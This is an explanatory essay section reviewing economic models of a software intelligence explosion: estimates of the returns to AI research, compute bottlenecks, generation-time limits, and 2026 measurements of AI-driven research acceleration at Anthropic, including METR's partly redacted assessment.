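A loop with r above 1 could still stop after a few doublings. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much progress such a loop would produce. Their simulation starts when a company deploys ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which is AI that can do all the work of AI research. They supposed that it replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They also assumed that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

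**The initial speed-up.** Labour is only one input to research, so 900 times as much labour speeds up progress by less than 900 times. Davidson and Houlden gave labour and compute equal weight, setting labour's share α (alpha) at 0.5, and set λ at 0.6. With these values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast gives a larger factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinkers don't duplicate each other's work. Multiplied together, these factors give about 15. Estimates based on asking AI researchers were 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

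**The returns to research.** They reached their median r of 1.2 in six steps:

| Step | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | Epoch's estimate, with wide margins |
| Add gains in capability | 2.8 | Judgement: doubled, from rough estimates of 1.7 and 2.5 times |
| Add improvements after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| Stop the growth of compute for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
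| Stop developing algorithms for ever larger hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Allow for returns getting worse before ASARA arrives | 1.2 | Depends on a guess about how far software can improve |

Only the first and fifth steps come fairly directly from data, and both use image recognition. The other adjustments are large enough to decide the result. If capability gains added nothing, for example, the same chain would end at about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

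Their r differs slightly from Epoch's. Since compute is fixed and labour has a share α in research, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). They define r as λα/β. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Without α, the ratio would be 2.4.

There must be a limit to how much software can improve on fixed hardware, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimated that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumed that training ASARA would take about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be an improvement of about four orders of magnitude, or two to six given the uncertainty.

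Davidson and Houlden then estimated how far human learning is from the limit. The brain takes in very little data for its size, for example, and people spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their jobs. AI systems could also share what they know more directly than by talking. Multiplying such factors gave 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude. They cut the top figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice, which brought the total to 6 to 16. These figures are mostly guesses, as they acknowledge. The largest recent gain in training efficiency they cite is only about two orders of magnitude.

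### The median case, worked through

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling after ASARA takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, or about 0.97 times as long if λα = 0.3 and r = 1.2.

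r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. The median limit is 11 years of progress away, or 44 doublings at four doublings a year. On those figures, r drops to 1 after about 7 doublings. By then a doubling takes a little under 10 days, and progress slows from there.

In the median case, the feedback loop adds little speed. ASARA's arrival makes progress eight times faster, and the loop then raises the pace by only about another sixth. Its main effect is to keep progress fast for longer. Extending the calculation gives about 25 doublings in the first year, compared with four per year before ASARA. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this equals about three years of overall progress.

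The full simulation draws the inputs at random from their ranges. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall progress happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that they happen within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

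The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated conversion. Ten years of overall progress would be 80 software doublings, but even the most distant limit, 16 years away at four doublings a year, allows only 64. The simulations seem to allow more improvement than the conversion implies.

Davidson and Houlden also tested the effect of retraining. They assumed that whenever the pace of progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. The results hardly changed. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA arrives, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about a third. That version also starts further from the limits and with a higher r, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start in itself makes such rapid progress more likely.

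The best-known forecast of the same period was more aggressive. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median of about one year from AI that outperforms the best human coders to superintelligence, with no growth in training compute. In a rough comparison, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a faster transition at about 20%. In December 2025, a revised model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the group expected less help from AI along the way.

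### Whether compute would stop the loop

Davidson and Houlden's formula lets extra labour make up for a lack of compute, with diminishing returns. If research needs some minimum amount of experimentation for each advance, the formula is wrong and the loop could stop early. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case:

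- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, and the condition is the original one, λ/β above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's share matters, and λα/β has to be above 1, as in Davidson and Houlden's model.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be below zero, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

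The last requirement is very demanding. If ideas did get easier to find in that way, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

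They then counted the experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which need more compute as those models grow. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Counting experiments this way also undermines Eth and Davidson's point about experiments coming to need less compute. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the company train a better frontier model with the same compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run doesn't change.

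Neither estimate is strong, because both use only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

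Erdil and Barnett had made the sceptical case earlier in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They noted that, of the fields Epoch had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, which suggests that software progress depends on compute. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they argued, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software had improved tenfold. They admitted that the evidence was poor and that AI research might be unusual. Factories seem a weak guide, because a researcher can often redesign an experiment to use less compute, while a factory worker can't do much without a machine.

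Small differences in σ greatly change the maximum speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considered a formula in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. If labour and compute have equal weight, the same formula with the manufacturing figure of 0.7 gives a maximum of about 5. Both values rule out unlimited acceleration, but a 30-fold speed-up would still be enormous.

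Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill returned to r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). Using the number of published papers to measure research effort, they got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues, who later built a projection on these figures, give 90% intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and of 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields.

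Adjusting these estimates for fixed compute weakens the case for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input, which leaves one third for labour. If σ is 1, every estimate of r has to be divided by three, and all the central values fall below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden adjust for fixed hardware in two steps, from 4 to 3 and then to 1.7, which together divide r by about 2.4. Using Ho and Whitfill's factor of three instead would lower their final median to about 0.9, so a modest disagreement about labour's share is enough to move the median across the threshold.

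Ho and Whitfill left open the possibility of an explosion, since their data could also be wrong in the other direction. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that is now standard in language models. Including academic research would probably raise r, because it has grown more slowly than research at the big AI companies. They also doubted the law of motion, which economists developed for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Most of these models also represent better AI as more copies of the same AI, but a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would.

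They thought further analysis of the existing data would add little, so they proposed experiments. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would help in choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. A third would measure how much of software progress comes from better data. Testing at the largest scale is the hardest part, because it takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

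## 2026: revised theory and the first measurements inside AI companies

The models of 2025 treat the feedback loop as continuous, so any improvement in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to train a new AI system before that system can help with research, and a large training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once. He shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

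### Generation time and the phases of an explosion

Suppose an AI's ability, A, starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. If improvement were continuous, with dA/dt = A² and time measured in generations, ability would become infinite after one generation. With separate generations of six months each, ability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every date because any period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount.

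Ability can reach infinity in finite time even if each generation adds only 1 to it, provided that each generation takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes three, and infinitely many fit into a year. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Solomonoff's series meets these conditions because each of his generations takes half as long as the last.

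Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so redesigning it would soon stop yielding improvements if the model stayed the same. Designing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

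Ord's result bears mainly on when a real acceleration would stop, and he sketches a plausible course in four phases. In phase 0, human researchers make ordinary exponential progress. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall towards machine speed, so the growth rate climbs. In phase 2, generation times have reached their minimum, and progress continues at a steady but much faster exponential rate. In phase 3, ability levels off near a ceiling. The chips, the type of algorithm or the training data could set that ceiling, which might be well below the best intelligence physically possible.

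Growth in phase 2 is steadily exponential only if each generation improves ability by about the same percentage. If the percentage gains kept rising, as they do in the A² example, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time. Most forecasters track doubling times, which can be misleading here because in the A² example the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to report their generation times as well.

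Some measures of ability could even reach infinity without much changing. For example, if an AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though its accuracy on those tasks has only risen to 100%.

### When the loops add up to more than 1

Hardware research is a second feedback loop, which can reinforce the software loop and be reinforced by it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) found that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause an explosion (growth to infinity in finite time) even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as Chan and colleagues report.

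Two weak loops can together sustain an acceleration. Suppose that 1% better software raises yearly software progress by 0.6% and yearly hardware progress by 0.5%, and that 1% better hardware raises hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both software and hardware improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, more than the 1% rise in their levels, so the percentage growth rate increases. In general, this happens when the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these four effects exceeds 1, and here it is 1.1. The hardware loop would still be slow, and by Ord's argument its long generation time would keep growth finite.

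Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to software and try to quantify it. They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if human researchers, compute and all other outside inputs stayed fixed. Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these two effects sum to more than 1.

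With full automation and the law of motion from the earlier models, the first loop has a strength of 1 − β and the second a strength of λ. Their sum is above 1 exactly when λ is above β, which is the old condition that r must be above 1. The new version also works when AI does only part of the research, so researchers can try to measure it now.

The calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, which means each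 point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

So far, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in Anthropic's models raises its engineers' productivity by about 9%. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain from AI, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points in between, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A survey of technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. However, these are averages over a period when AI was probably becoming more useful for research, so the newest models may add more per point.

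The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly gain, which puts the threshold a little above 9% in the same formula. With a tenfold gain, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls below 8%, and the current 9% would already exceed it. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, Tom Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill described the calibration as "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

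Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only for a while. If AI helps with some algorithms and not others, progress can come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and the other process limits further gains. AI might also get much better at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the work that matters to most of the economy.

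A further problem for a software-only explosion is that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large models. If that remains true, a company with a fixed stock of compute could discover excellent algorithms that it could not use. Past data would then overstate how much software could improve without more chips.

### How long a tenfold acceleration would take

Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculated how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^0.39, where A is now the quality of software, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

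4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be a little more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The value of λ is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The same r is compatible with very different speeds, depending on λ. If λ is 0.6, the value that Davidson and Houlden used, and r stays at about 1.39, then β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress then takes 20 doublings, or about three years, to become ten times faster.

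Twenty doublings would make software about a million times better, and diminishing returns might set in well before that. Suppose r falls steadily to zero over 44 doublings, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case. Starting from 1.39, r would drop below 1 after about 12 doublings. Progress would peak at about six times its initial pace if λ is 1.40, and at about twice that pace if λ is 0.6.

The 17-month calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, which would slow progress. It also leaves out any immediate jump in speed when AI takes over all the research. Davidson and Houlden's median for that jump was a factor of eight, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers. The calculation works better as an illustration of what r above 1 could mean than as a forecast.

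### Measurements from inside the companies

By this time, AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

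The formula in Davidson's 2023 model implies that automating 26% of research tasks would speed up research by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5. But the formula assumes that people would otherwise have done those tasks. If AI's share includes work that nobody would have bothered with before, the speed-up is smaller.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

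METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

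*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing data matters because the public record is ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased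 models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

The redactions also hide most of the reasoning about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which called it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

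Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She presented this as her own reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's safety policy.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the companies' own reports on their models show mixed results on benchmarks of AI research skill. AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but it solves few of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a later model, still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

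These weaknesses are compatible with METR's finding. An AI that writes most of the code and runs experiments can greatly speed up a research team while people still do the tasks it can't. Those tasks could also limit the acceleration by becoming the bottleneck once everything else was fast. But the gap may be closing. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

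### Why faster progress need not sustain itself

A weak loop can double the pace of research. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through AI's help with research, to a further gain of 0.5%. That produces another 0.25%, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, eventually produces twice as much progress as it would without the loop. The pace stays doubled as long as those inputs keep growing at the same rate, and progress slows if they stop growing. The 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated corresponds to a loop of about 0.56, which would eventually multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by about 2.3.

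METR's factor of two is therefore roughly what a loop well below the threshold would produce. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a factor of two on its way up, so we can't use the figure to distinguish between them. METR compared the average pace in two periods, but showing that acceleration is self-sustaining requires evidence that the pace would keep rising with outside inputs fixed.

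Those inputs were growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that runs far more AI gets more research done even if the AI hasn't improved. METR found that training compute didn't explain the speed-up at Anthropic, but this doesn't rule out an effect from the compute that runs AI researchers, which is a separate input.

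Researchers can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more AI without knowing how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
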